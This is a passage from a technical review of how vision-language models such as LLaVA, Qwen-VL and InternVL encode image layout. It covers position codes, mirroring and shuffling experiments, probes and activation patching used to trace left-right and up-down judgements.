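Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to similar distractors in visual search, which fits this account. Haputhanthri and colleagues also found that training the model to write each object's coordinates greatly reduced its attention to distractors and increased its attention to the target. But neither finding comes from the matching heads in the caption task, where the interference would have to occur.

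The 2026 version repeats the patching experiment on four more models but replaces only the output of the position-identifier heads. The table compares its results with those of the outside reproduction on three-by-three grids. Each cell gives accuracy on feature-rich scenes, then on feature-poor scenes before and after the patch.

| Model | 2026 version | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3%; 27.5% → 32.1% | 66.6%; 44.5% → 48.7% |
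| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0%; 41.2% → 51.6% | 76.3%; 70.5% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2%; 69.0% → 80.1% | 99.0%; 92.9% → 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9%; 51.2% → 62.3% | 97.9%; 95.5% → 99.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | not included | 99.8%; 94.1% → 91.1% |

In the 2026 version, the patch closes between 11% and 50% of the gap. In the reproduction, it helps three models and slightly harms two, including Qwen2-VL. Even without the patch, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51% on feature-poor scenes in the 2026 version and 96% in the reproduction, so details such as the prompt or the number of objects must matter a great deal. The Qwen models made so few errors in the reproduction that it is a weak test of the patch on them, but it does cast doubt on how much shared features normally reduce their accuracy.

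### Visual indexes in people

Assouel and colleagues compare position identifiers with visual indexing theory, an account of human vision. In *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, Pylyshyn (2001) argues that vision needs something like the word "that", which picks out a thing without describing it. He proposes that people have four or five visual indexes. Each attaches to an object and stays with it, so other mental processes can return to the object to check its colour or shape.

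An experiment by Mary Jo Nissen from 1985, which Pylyshyn discusses, comes remarkably close to the proposed steps in Qwen2-VL. People received one feature of an object, such as its colour, as a cue and had to report its location and shape. The probability of getting both right was about equal to the product of two others:

*P*(location and shape | colour) = *P*(location | colour) × *P*(shape | location)

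If people found the location from the colour 80% of the time and the shape from the location 90% of the time, they would get both right 72% of the time. Nissen concluded that people use the colour to find a location and the location to find the shape.

Pylyshyn argues that because the objects in such experiments stay still, people may be selecting the object itself rather than its location. Tracking experiments can separate the two. In a typical one, several identical items appear on a screen, some flash, and then all of them move unpredictably for around ten seconds. People can track up to five flashed items among ten. In an early study, they were right more than 85% of the time, while a simulated strategy of visiting each item in turn and storing its latest location did much worse. In Pylyshyn's theory, an index therefore represents neither an object's features nor its location.

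Unlike visual indexes, position identifiers represent a place, at least relative to other objects. A visual index attaches to an object because of an event such as its sudden appearance, without the viewer first registering its properties, whereas the matching heads select an object that fits a description. Qwen2-VL also showed no sign of a limit of four or five objects in the caption task, where it scored 99% with nine distinct objects. However, the caption lets the model store the places of the named objects at separate words, which people tracking moving items can't do.

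Pylyshyn's objection to Nissen's experiment also applies to Qwen2-VL. In a still image, an identifier for an object and an identifier for its place lead to the same answers. A video in which two objects swap places could distinguish the two, because an identifier taken from the first frame would follow either the object or the place.

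## Mirroring the position code: how a row of tokens keeps a two-dimensional layout

The position information that Assouel and colleagues swapped between objects was in the image tokens' own vectors. It could have come from the vision encoder's position code, from the language model's position code in earlier layers, or from the patches' appearance. Later experiments separate these sources by changing a position code without changing the image.

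### Four by four

Suppose an image has only 16 patches, which the model numbers row by row:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Row 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

As in LLaVA's wider grid, vertical neighbours are separated in the sequence. Patch 9 is directly below patch 5 but comes four steps later, while patches 3 and 4 are one step apart although they lie at opposite edges of the image. Attention alone can't recover this layout, because it compares the contents of vectors. Without a position code, the encoder would treat the 16 patches as an unordered set. The language model would have at least some clue to their order, because each token can draw only on earlier ones.

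### Absolute, rotary and multimodal codes

The simplest remedy is to learn a separate vector for every position. If *x*ᵢ is the vector of patch *i* and *e*ᵢ is the learned vector for its position, the encoder starts from the sum

*x*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 577 of these absolute embeddings, one for each patch of its 24-by-24 grid and one for a summary token. The encoder receives no explicit information about which patches share a column, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, found distinct rows and columns when they projected the embeddings of LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B onto a plane. However, a fixed set of embeddings requires images of a fixed size.

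A rotary code adds nothing to the vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* get the score

|*q*| |*k*| cos((*m* − *n*)*θ* + *φ*)

where *θ* is the turn per position and *φ* is the angle between the two arrows before turning. The contents of the tokens determine *φ*, and position enters only through the difference *m* − *n*. Suppose *θ* is 30 degrees and both arrows have length one. If *φ* is zero, a key one step to the left and a key one step to the right both score cos 30° = 0.87, so the head can't distinguish the two sides. If *φ* is −90 degrees, the key on the left scores 0.5 and the one on the right scores −0.5. A head of this second kind favours whatever lies to the left and copies some of it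 into the current vector. In this way, a position code can leave a trace in the content that later layers read.

Text models use a one-dimensional version, in which *m* and *n* are places in the sequence. In the 4-by-4 grid, patches 3 and 4 then have the same offset as patches 5 and 6, and the model has to learn how wide the rows are. A two-dimensional rotary code reserves some pairs of entries for the column *c* and others for the row *r*. With one pair for each and arrows of length one, the score is

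cos((*c* − *c*′)*θ* + *φ*(column)) + cos((*r* − *r*′)*θ* + *φ*(row))

Patches 5 and 6 are now one column apart in the same row, while patches 3 and 4 are three columns and one row apart. The code depends on offsets, so it also works for images of different sizes.

The multimodal rotary code, which Alibaba introduced with Qwen2-VL, gives every token in the language model three position indices: time, height and width. All patches of a still image share a time index, so the offset between patches 5 and 9 is (0, 1, 0). A text token has no height or width, so Qwen's code gives it the same number for all three indices.

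### Which design works better

Designers disagree about how to divide the pairs of entries among the three indices. Pairs that turn quickly separate nearby tokens far better than pairs that turn slowly. Some variants of the multimodal code interleave the indices so that each gets both fast and slow pairs, while others assign the indices to different attention heads. *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* (2025) compares these designs and reports that its own variants outperform the existing ones on a range of benchmarks.

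Giving text tokens a height and a width has a side effect, because the attention between a word and a patch then depends on where the patch lies, whatever it shows. This might help the model connect words to regions, or it might be an arbitrary preference for some parts of the image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, point out that no single set of indices can remove this preference and keep the image's layout. If *R* is the rotation for a given offset, then for a word *x* and two patches *a* and *b*,

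*R*(*b* − *a*) = *R*(*a* − *x*)ᵀ *R*(*b* − *x*)

If the word has the same rotation to both patches, the right-hand side cancels out and the code no longer distinguishes the patches. The researchers therefore used one set of indices for attention between text and image and another for attention among image tokens. The layout among image tokens helped with tasks that require finding an exact region, while the spatial preference between words and patches helped little and sometimes did harm.

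Long image sequences cause a further problem, because rotary attention tends to weaken with distance. LLaVA-Next encodes both a thumbnail and a high-resolution version of each image, which can put two tokens for the same spot far apart in the sequence. *ID-Align* (2025) addresses this by giving each high-resolution token the index of the matching thumbnail token. This improved performance on the relation questions in the MMBench benchmark by 6.09%.

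A better benchmark score doesn't show which position code a trained model uses to distinguish left from right. Flipping the image doesn't either, because it changes the encoder's input, the contents of the patches and the order in which tokens reach the language model.

### Mirroring the columns and nothing else

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, changed one of these at a time. They kept every pixel in place and replaced each patch's column index *c* in the encoder with

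*c*′ = *W* − 1 − *c*

where *W* is the width of the grid. In a grid four patches wide, columns 0, 1, 2, 3 become 3, 2, 1, 0. If a cup lies in column 0 and a plate in column 3, the encoder processes the cup as if it were on the far right. The researchers then compared the model's answer with its answer to the same image after a real flip.

The models encode position in several ways. Qwen2.5-VL uses a two-dimensional rotary code in its encoder and the multimodal code in its language model. InternVL3 uses learned absolute embeddings in its encoder and a one-dimensional rotary code in its language model. Qwen3-VL's encoder uses both absolute embeddings and a rotary code, and the researchers mirrored both.

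The table covers 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench, a set of questions about photographs. The first two columns of figures give the share of answers that match the model's answer to the flipped image. The last column gives the share of answers that changed when the researchers mirrored the column indices in the language model instead of flipping the image. This last column includes only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image.

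| Model | Match without any edit | Match with encoder columns mirrored | Changed by mirroring the language model's columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.0% | 87.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 2.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 1.2% |

Mirroring the language model's columns changed at most 2.8% of these answers across all the option orders and image settings the researchers tried. In the reverse experiment, they flipped the pixels but restored the original column indices, and the answer moved away from the flipped-image answer on 84.1% of the questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91.4% in Qwen3-VL-4B. Like the main experiment, this shows that the models follow the indices more than the appearance of the patches.

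Part of this result follows from the architecture. Apart from the position code, an encoder processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies, so mirroring the indices is close to moving every patch to the opposite column. It was harder to predict which layers produce the effect. In Qwen2.5-VL, only 4 of the encoder's 32 layers let patches attend to the whole image, and the other 28 restrict attention to small windows. In the 7-billion-parameter model, mirroring the columns in just the four whole-image layers flipped 95.4% of the answers, as many as mirroring them in every layer. Mirroring them in the last layer alone flipped 72.5%, and mirroring them in all 28 windowed layers flipped 6.7%.

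Up-down answers depend less on the encoder's position code. Mirroring the row indices changed about half to 70% of them on CV-Bench, and about 80% on the two-object photographs of What's Up. The patches may offer other evidence, since a mug standing on a plate looks different from one hidden under it. Models also use the row code to answer questions about depth. They tend to answer that an object higher in the image is farther away, and mirroring the rows changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which object was closer, while mirroring the columns changed 19.7%.

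### Reversal or disruption

With only two possible answers, any edit that disrupts the model can look like a reversal, so Cui and colleagues also rearranged the columns in other ways. A half-grid shift, which turns columns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 0, 1, flipped 77.6% to 84.0% of the answers that were correct in both orientations, nearly as many as mirroring did.

The shift reverses the order of two objects on opposite sides of the midline, but keeps the order of most pairs on the same side. To find out whether order matters, the researchers located both objects in some of the photographs and compared random rearrangements of the columns. Rearrangements that reversed the two objects flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than those that kept them in order. Rearrangements that kept the order still flipped 17% to 44% of answers, so disruption causes a good part of the changes.

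In InternVL3-2B, the shift flipped 97% of the answers when it kept the objects in order and 83% when it reversed them, so order can't explain its effect. However, the shift moves every object to the other half of the image. A model that bases its answer mainly on which half the cup is in would change its answer each time. The experiments don't separate this shortcut from a real comparison of the cup's and plate's positions.

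What's Up offers four answers (left, right, on and under), so a changed answer would land on the opposite side a third of the time by chance. Under the mirror, nearly all the left-right answers changed, and 72% to 95% of them became the opposite side. Under random rearrangements, only 3% to 39% of the changed answers became the opposite side in the Qwen models, although the figure was 40% to 84% in InternVL3-2B. The half-grid shift again had much the same effect as the mirror. The direction of the answers therefore follows the code, at least when the new arrangement keeps large blocks of the image together.

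Qwen2.5-VL-3B needs separate treatment because it is biased toward answering "left". It answered "left" to 71% of the CV-Bench questions, although that was correct for only 48%. Mirroring the position code flipped all of its correct "right" answers but only 62% of its correct "left" ones, so some of the flips from "right" to "left" reflect this bias.

Mirroring the position code also damages abilities that have nothing to do with left and right. On 788 counting questions, the two Qwen2.5-VL models lost 16 and 18 points of accuracy with the columns mirrored, and 23 and 26 points with the rows mirrored. Flipping the image itself made no difference. Mirroring the code leaves the pixels inside each patch in their original orientation, so an object's outlines may no longer join up from one patch to the next. When reading single printed words under the mirror, the models got none right, but about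 a third of their readings began with the word's last letters in reverse.

### What the language model's own code contributes

The null result for the language model is weak evidence in Qwen2.5-VL, because its multimodal position code assigns the column index to the slowest-turning pairs of entries. In an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians, or about a third of a degree. Such a small edit could hardly affect the model, but for the same reason the model can hardly have used these indices to find columns.

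InternVL3-2B provides a stronger test, because mirroring its indices changes the angles by 18 degrees on average, yet its answers stayed the same. Cui and colleagues also put the image tokens in mirrored order while keeping each token's index, to test whether the language model infers direction from token order. This changed 2% to 3% of the left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B, and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B. In Qwen2.5-VL, reversing the order of the rows, which should not affect left and right, changed slightly more of these answers.

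According to Cui and colleagues, an earlier study, *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), masked, shuffled or fixed the position indices of each axis in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two other models. Spatial accuracy depended more on the encoder's position code than on the language model's, and removing the encoder's column code ruined the answers "left" and "right" on What's Up. This shows that the encoder's code is necessary. Mirroring the code shows that changing it alone is usually enough to change the answer, though the comparison with other rearrangements limits how specific this effect is.

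Li and colleagues studied how such a code might come to represent direction. They analysed a two-dimensional rotary encoder in a simplified scene with two one-patch objects, and split the attention between the objects into horizontal and vertical parts. In trained models, the horizontal part was associated with judgements of left and right. Strengthening the signal in the slow-turning pairs of dimensions, where positions are hard to tell apart, also improved spatial reasoning. Mirroring the code tests whether the answer reverses too, which neither result shows.

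The language model may still hold some backup spatial information. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's column code, left-right accuracy fell to between 48% and 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered only 47 questions correctly in both orientations, and InternVL3-2B answered 44. Mirroring both the indices and the token order in the language model now flipped about 30% of these answers. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* reports a similar split using different methods, with a dominant signal from the encoder, spread even over background tokens, and a secondary one in the language model.

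### Position fades and returns

If the encoder supplies the layout, each image token's position should be readable from the encoder's output. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, trained a linear probe at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5-8B to predict each token's row and column. The probes did well in the encoders' early layers but could recover little of the position by the last ones. The connector's output still clearly marked the image's four corners. In the language model, accuracy started low, rose quickly and peaked around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and layer 7 in InternVL-3.5. The LLaVA peaks are close to those Liu, Li and colleagues had found with household photographs.

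Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the language model reconstructs position rather than relying on the encoder for it. They also shuffled all the image tokens just before they entered the language model, then asked the model to draw a box around an object. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three levels of strictness, and the accuracy in listing the image's objects.

| Model | Box: normal order | Box: all tokens shuffled | Box: only the object's tokens shuffled | Object named: normal → all shuffled |
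|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.3% | 1.9% | 35.3% | 58.1% → 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.0% | 0.3% | 45.2% | 65.3% → 67.0% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 72.6% | 4.7% | 37.7% | 83.3% → 81.2% |

The models can evidently name an object whatever the order of its tokens, but they need the order to locate it. The researchers suggest that the outline of the object's tokens sets the box, however the tokens are arranged inside it. This fits LLaVA, where shuffling tokens within the object had almost no effect. It fits InternVL-3.5 less well, since the same shuffling cut its success rate by about half.

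The apparent contradiction with the findings of Cui and colleagues may arise because a box requires coordinates, while "left of the plate" requires only a comparison. The vector over the cup might lose its own column number in the encoder and still contain information about a plate to its right. A probe for the token's position would miss that information, and shuffling the tokens would not remove it.

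In Qwen2.5-VL, though, even bounding boxes seem to depend on the encoder's position code. Cui and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model to locate objects from phrases that contained "left" or "right". When they mirrored the column positions in the encoder, the model gave the same box as for a truly flipped image in 57% of cases, compared with 4% when they mirrored those in the language model. The language model's column positions barely rotate its vectors, so Qwen2.5-VL may have had to learn to get coordinates from its encoder, whereas LLaVA could get them from the sequence.

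### Shuffled tokens and long vectors

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, had earlier shuffled the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found little effect. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points on four standard benchmarks, and from 56.6% to 56.3% on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench. They took this to suggest that the language model treats an image as a "bag of tokens".

The benchmarks may not require the layout. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with the 576 image tokens averaged into one, accuracy on three of these benchmarks fell by at most 8.5%. Cui and colleagues report that a later version of this work applied the shuffle to synthetic images of coloured shapes, where the model can't infer the answer from typical arrangements of objects, and accuracy dropped sharply. LLaVA's language model therefore uses the order of the tokens when it has no easier way to answer.

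Qi and colleagues blame LLaVA's poor spatial reasoning on the length of its image vectors. When they enter the language model, the image vectors have lengths of about 10 to 1,000, while the text vectors have lengths of about 0.3 to 1. The rotary formula multiplies the cosine by |*q*| and |*k*|, so the researchers argue that long image vectors would produce excessive attention scores. The model learns to compensate by giving image tokens little weight, which shrinks the position signal.

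However, language models of this type rescale every vector before they compute queries and keys, so a vector's length should not directly affect the attention score. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) offers an explanation consistent with this rescaling. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a text vector of length 1, the text vector turns by 45 degrees. The same addition would turn an image vector of length 100 by about half a degree. Image tokens therefore change direction much more slowly from layer to layer, which makes it harder for the model to combine them with the text.

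Rescaling the image vectors helps only a little. Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with image vectors of about the same length as text vectors, and accuracy on the synthetic images rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. When they also added features from earlier layers of the encoder, accuracy reached 64.8%. This second, larger gain fits the finding that position fades in the encoder's last layers. Even then, the model correctly answered only 41% to 51% of the questions about relative position.

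*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, by the same team, attribute spatial errors to CLIP-style encoders and to flattening the image into a one-dimensional sequence. The team retrained versions of LLaVA with other encoders, with and without a two-dimensional rotary position code. Cui and colleagues note that the code improved results on some benchmarks and worsened them on others. Retraining also changes everything the model learns from its input, so a gain can't show which source of position information an existing model uses.

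Shortcuts in benchmarks can't fully explain why the mirror and shuffle results disagree, because mirroring the language model's columns changed at most 1.5% of the left-right answers even on What's Up, where the arrangements are controlled. The shuffle is a more severe edit, because it scatters each object's tokens across the sequence and may stop the model from treating them as one object, whereas a mirror keeps neighbouring tokens together. The models also differ, since Qi and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5, while Cui and colleagues tested only newer models, most of which are much better at telling left from right. Mirroring the position code in LLaVA's encoder, or shuffling Qwen3-VL's tokens on the synthetic images, would help show which difference matters.

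A model can have a usable layout and still answer wrongly. Cui and colleagues took the questions that Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B had answered wrongly and swapped the two objects in each question, which should reverse the answer. In 64% to 93% of cases, the model gave the same relation again. It might say both that the cup is left of the plate and that the plate is left of the cup. Some of this is a preference for one word, and some may come from failing to find an object or ignoring the second one. It would also occur if the model registered a relation but did not bind it to the objects in the question. For one model, at least, better use of the layout mattered more than a better encoder. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned on spatial tasks. When Cui and colleagues connected its language model to the original encoder, it kept the full gain in accuracy. Its encoder with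 the original language model scored 4.1 points lower than the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

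## Left or right: tracing a spatial answer through the model

To answer "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", a model has to find both animals, match each one's location to its name in the question, and compare the two locations in the order the question gives. The encoder's position code supplies the layout, but any of these later steps can go wrong. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately, on different models and with slightly different questions, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

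Much of this work uses What's Up, the same two-object photographs used to test CLIP and the position code. In a second part of What's Up, one object is in front of or behind the other, rather than on or under it. Amita Kamath and colleagues published What's Up in 2023 together with COCO-spatial, which has 440 questions about pairs of objects in everyday photographs from COCO.

### Order in strips

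Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) started at the encoder in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (first released as *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models*). Their images showed three coloured squares in a row or a column, and the model had to name the colour of the square to the left of, to the right of, above or below the middle one. Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4b were right at least 98% of the time, and Pixtral-12B 55%. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the vector at the last token held the requested square's place in the row in layers 20 to 22 and its colour from layer 23, much like the two-step retrieval that Assouel and colleagues found.

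To find where the order comes from, the researchers trained a linear probe on image tokens entering the language model. The probe learned to classify tokens over the squares as left, middle or right, and it was almost perfect on new images. When they applied it to the background, it gave the empty areas above and below each square the same label as the square, so its output formed three vertical strips. For squares in a column, the strips were horizontal.

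These strips begin as a trace of the position code. Gemma-3-4b's encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at the start. A probe at this point gave a square's label a probability of 0.90 on background tokens in the same column and 0.20 elsewhere. Attention has not yet run, so the background tokens cannot contain information about the squares. Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder applies its rotary position code only inside attention. In that model, the strips were absent at the start and formed over the first five to ten layers.

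A token's column doesn't tell you whether its object is first or last in the row. To separate absolute position from order in the row, Cui, Prakash and colleagues shifted the row of squares so that the rightmost square in one layout occupied the same spot as the leftmost square in the other. They trained one probe on both layouts. A probe that used only the column would have to give both squares in the shared spot the same label, so it could classify at most five of the six squares correctly, or 83%. The probe scored 81% at the start of Gemma's encoder and 99% by layer 10, so the encoder adds information about where a square lies relative to the others. A probe trained on one layout did badly on the other, which shows that the encoder also keeps the absolute position.

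The researchers then tested whether the model uses these signals. They replaced the tokens over the left square with tokens over a right-hand square of the same colour from another image, and did the reverse for the right square. This swaps the information about place but leaves the colours where they were. If the model relies on that information, it should name the colour of the wrong square. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing only the tokens over the squares did not reliably change the answer. Replacing the whole strips reversed the answer at every stage from the language model's input to about layer 24.

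A square covers 4 of the 144 image tokens and a strip covers 48, so swapping two strips replaces two thirds of the image. When only the squares are swapped, the background still encodes the old order, and the model's answer may depend on the larger of the two conflicting signals. The result shows that the object's tokens are not enough to determine the answer. Swapping only the background would show how much it contributes by itself.

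Strip swaps also reversed answers in the other four models, with some differences. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the swap had no effect at the language model's input but worked from layer 1 on. This fits the model's design, in which extra connectors bring encoder features into the first three layers. In Gemma-3-4b, swapping the encoder's output did not reverse answers about squares in a column. In Pixtral-12B, the swap worked only in layers 8 to 17, so its language model seems to compute the order itself.

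### Removing the signal and strengthening it

To see what the language model can do alone, Cui, Prakash and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy on the squares, where guessing would give 33%, fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma-3-4b. On pictures of everyday objects, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell to 19%.

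Swapping only the tokens over the squares now reversed Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, in layers 11 to 20. The language model had evidently rebuilt some information about the squares' order and placed it in those tokens. The rebuilt signal mostly represented order, whereas the encoder's signal represented both order and absolute position.

The edit may not have removed everything the encoder supplies. In an empty image, the background tokens presumably still mark their own columns, as Gemma's do from the start, and the language model could use them. This backup seems weak on photographs, where accuracy on left and right fell to about chance when Cui, Yang and colleagues, who mirrored the position code, removed the encoder's column information altogether.

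Cui, Prakash and colleagues suggest that Pixtral scored poorly on the squares because it has only this weaker mechanism. But in their tests with two answer options, Pixtral scored 97% on scenes built from What's Up photographs and 90% on COCO-spatial. Its low score on the squares may therefore come from the format, which required the model to complete a sentence with a single word.

The next experiment strengthened the encoder's signal on COCO-spatial. The researchers added a position probe's weights *w* for each label to every image token *x*, multiplied by a strength *α*:

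*x*′ = *x* + *αw*

They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

| Condition | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4b |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 53% |
| Random directions, best strength for each question | 65% | 57% |
| Order directions, best strength for each question | 82% | 72% |
| Order directions, one strength, only errors tested again | 77% | 65% |
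| Order directions, one strength, all questions tested again | 71% | 54% |
| No change, but step-by-step reasoning in words | 75% | 46% |

The gains to 82% and 72% are upper bounds, because the researchers used whichever strength corrected each question and assumed that every correct answer would stay correct. When they fixed the strength at 6 and retested all the questions, the edit turned 6% of Qwen2-VL-2B's correct answers and 19% of Gemma's into wrong ones, which left Gemma with almost no gain.

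A fairer test of whether the order directions matter is to choose the strength on some errors and apply it to others. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the order directions then corrected 18 of 52 errors, compared with 9 for random directions. In Gemma, they corrected 15 of 62, compared with 7. Both advantages are smaller than in the main figures.

It is also unclear how the edit works. It makes the same addition to every image token, so it does not mark the dog as left or the cat as right. Any improvement must come from how later layers respond to it. In Qwen2-VL-2B, weights from a left-right probe corrected 33% of the errors about above and below, compared with 35% for weights from a vertical probe and 2% for random directions. Cui, Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared code for "first" and "second" along either axis.

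### From the picture to the word "dog"

In the squares experiment the answer was a colour, but for the question about the dog and the cat it is the relation between them. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* that the model first attaches each object's position to its name in the question.

They ran LLaVA on a photograph from COCO-spatial and on its mirror image, with the same question. One layer at a time, they replaced some of the activations from the first run with those from the second, and measured how far the answer moved towards the one for the mirror image. Replacing activations at the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth. Replacing those at the text tokens had more effect in later layers. Replacing only those at the two object words changed the answer only in a narrow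 band of middle layers. The spatial information therefore seems to pass from the image to the object words and then to other text positions.

A control that changed the image's colours instead of mirroring it gave erratic results. The measure divides by the difference between the model's answers to the two images. Changing colours hardly affects an answer about left and right, so the control divides by a number close to zero and is of little use.

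To isolate the information at the object words, the researchers placed rendered objects on a 4-by-4 grid over natural backgrounds. Let *φ*(*o*, *i*, *j*) be the activation of the word for object *o* when the object lies in cell (*i*, *j*). They first subtracted the word's average activation over all 16 cells:

*δ*(*o*, *i*, *j*) = *φ*(*o*, *i*, *j*) − mean of *φ*(*o*, *i*′, *j*′) over all cells (*i*′, *j*′)

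This removes what the word has in common wherever the object is, including its meaning. They then averaged over objects:

*Δ*(*i*, *j*) = mean of *δ*(*o*, *i*, *j*) over all objects *o*

The result, *Δ*(*i*, *j*), is the spatial identifier for that cell. The researchers extracted these identifiers from 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The 16 identifiers formed a rough grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical axis. In some models, the two axes were far from perpendicular, so those models may partly confuse the two directions.

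### Deriving the identifier from the position code

Kang and colleagues also give a simplified derivation of why such identifiers should arise. Suppose the image token at place *p* is a sum of content and position:

*x*(*p*) = *s*(*p*) + *Pψ*(*p*)

Here *s*(*p*) represents what is there, *ψ*(*p*) is the position code for that place, and the matrix *P* converts the code into the format of the token. Suppose also that an attention head at the word "dog" gives all its weight to the patch *p** that shows the dog. The head then adds *Wx*(*p**) to the word's vector, where *W* combines the head's value and output matrices. If the dog's content is the same wherever it lies, subtracting the average over places cancels the content and leaves

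*Δ*(*p**) = *WP*(*ψ*(*p**) − mean of *ψ*)

The matrices are fixed once training ends, so the identifier is a linear function of the position code. In a one-dimensional example, suppose the code is the column number, from 0 to 3, with an average of 1.5. The identifiers for the four columns are then −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the same vector. If the output scores for "left" and "right" differ along that vector, the preference for "right" grows steadily as the dog moves right.

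In practice, attention spreads over many patches, and the encoder mixes content with position. The researchers therefore checked how well a linear map from the position code fits the identifiers they had extracted. Maps restricted to three dimensions explained 85% of the variation in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 87% in Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and 90% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two dimensions, which should be enough for a flat grid, explained only 46% to 61%. The researchers measured the fit on the same places they had used to find the map, so it was almost bound to be good. Mirroring the position codes reversed most left-right answers, which is stronger evidence that the encoder's code determines what the object words receive.

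### Moving an object in words only

If the model uses the identifiers, changing them should change its answer about where an object is. Kang and colleagues tested this by adding the identifier for one side to an object's word and subtracting the identifier for the mirrored position, while leaving the photograph unchanged. Across the 11 models, this reversed a median of 64.6% of the answers on COCO-spatial, compared with 29.5% for noise vectors of the same length.

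The added vectors were five times as long as the word's own activation, which explains why even noise reversed so many answers. The researchers also reported the three layers with the strongest effect in each model. The identifiers clearly have more effect than noise, but the experiment doesn't show that a change of natural size would be enough to reverse an answer.

This information is found mainly, but not only, at the object words. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the edit reversed 72% of answers when applied to the object words and 48% when applied to the words "left" and "right". In LLaVA-13b, the figures were 48% and 15%.

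Colour words seem to receive identifiers too, a possibility that the swaps by Saravanan and colleagues had left open. In another test, the two pictures showed the same objects in the same places but with their colours exchanged, and the question was about colour. Replacing the activations of the colour words changed the answer, while replacing those of the object's name, as expected, did not. However, the colour word might contain a direct link to the object instead of its place.

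The identifiers represent a flat grid with no separate axis for depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving an object's identifier upwards made "above" and "front" more likely and "behind" less likely. This is the opposite of the link in Qwen2.5-VL, which tends to treat higher objects as farther away. But elsewhere the paper groups "above" with "behind", so the direction of the link in LLaVA is uncertain. Either way, LLaVA also appears to infer depth from height.

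### Through the question or straight from the image

The last token could get the answer from the question's words or directly from the image tokens. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in Qwen3-VL-4B using pairs of images that require different answers to the same question. They ran the model on the first image but replaced the activations of all the question's words, in every layer, with those from the run on the second. The image tokens then supported one answer and the words supported the other. The table gives the share of the model's answers that matched the one supported by the words.

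| Question | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3% |
| Where is the object in relation to another? | 98% | 91% |
| Where is the object in the image? | 0% | 90% |

The model therefore answers questions about relations through the words, and identifies objects directly from the image. The route depends on the picture when the question is about an object's place in the whole image. The researchers suggest this is because photographs contain other objects, so the model may first have to find the one in the question. When the prompt listed the possible answers, some of the information about an object's identity also travelled through the words.

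This helps explain why the earlier accounts seem to disagree. Cui, Prakash and colleagues could reverse answers by editing image tokens up to about layer 24, while Kang and colleagues found that the image tokens lost their influence in the middle layers. Salazar and colleagues point out that the tasks differ. To name the colour of a square, the model uses position only to find the square, then has to return to the image for the colour. Once position information has reached the object words, the model can state a relation without returning to the image. The encoder's order signal and the spatial identifiers are therefore successive stages, after which the model's path depends on the question.

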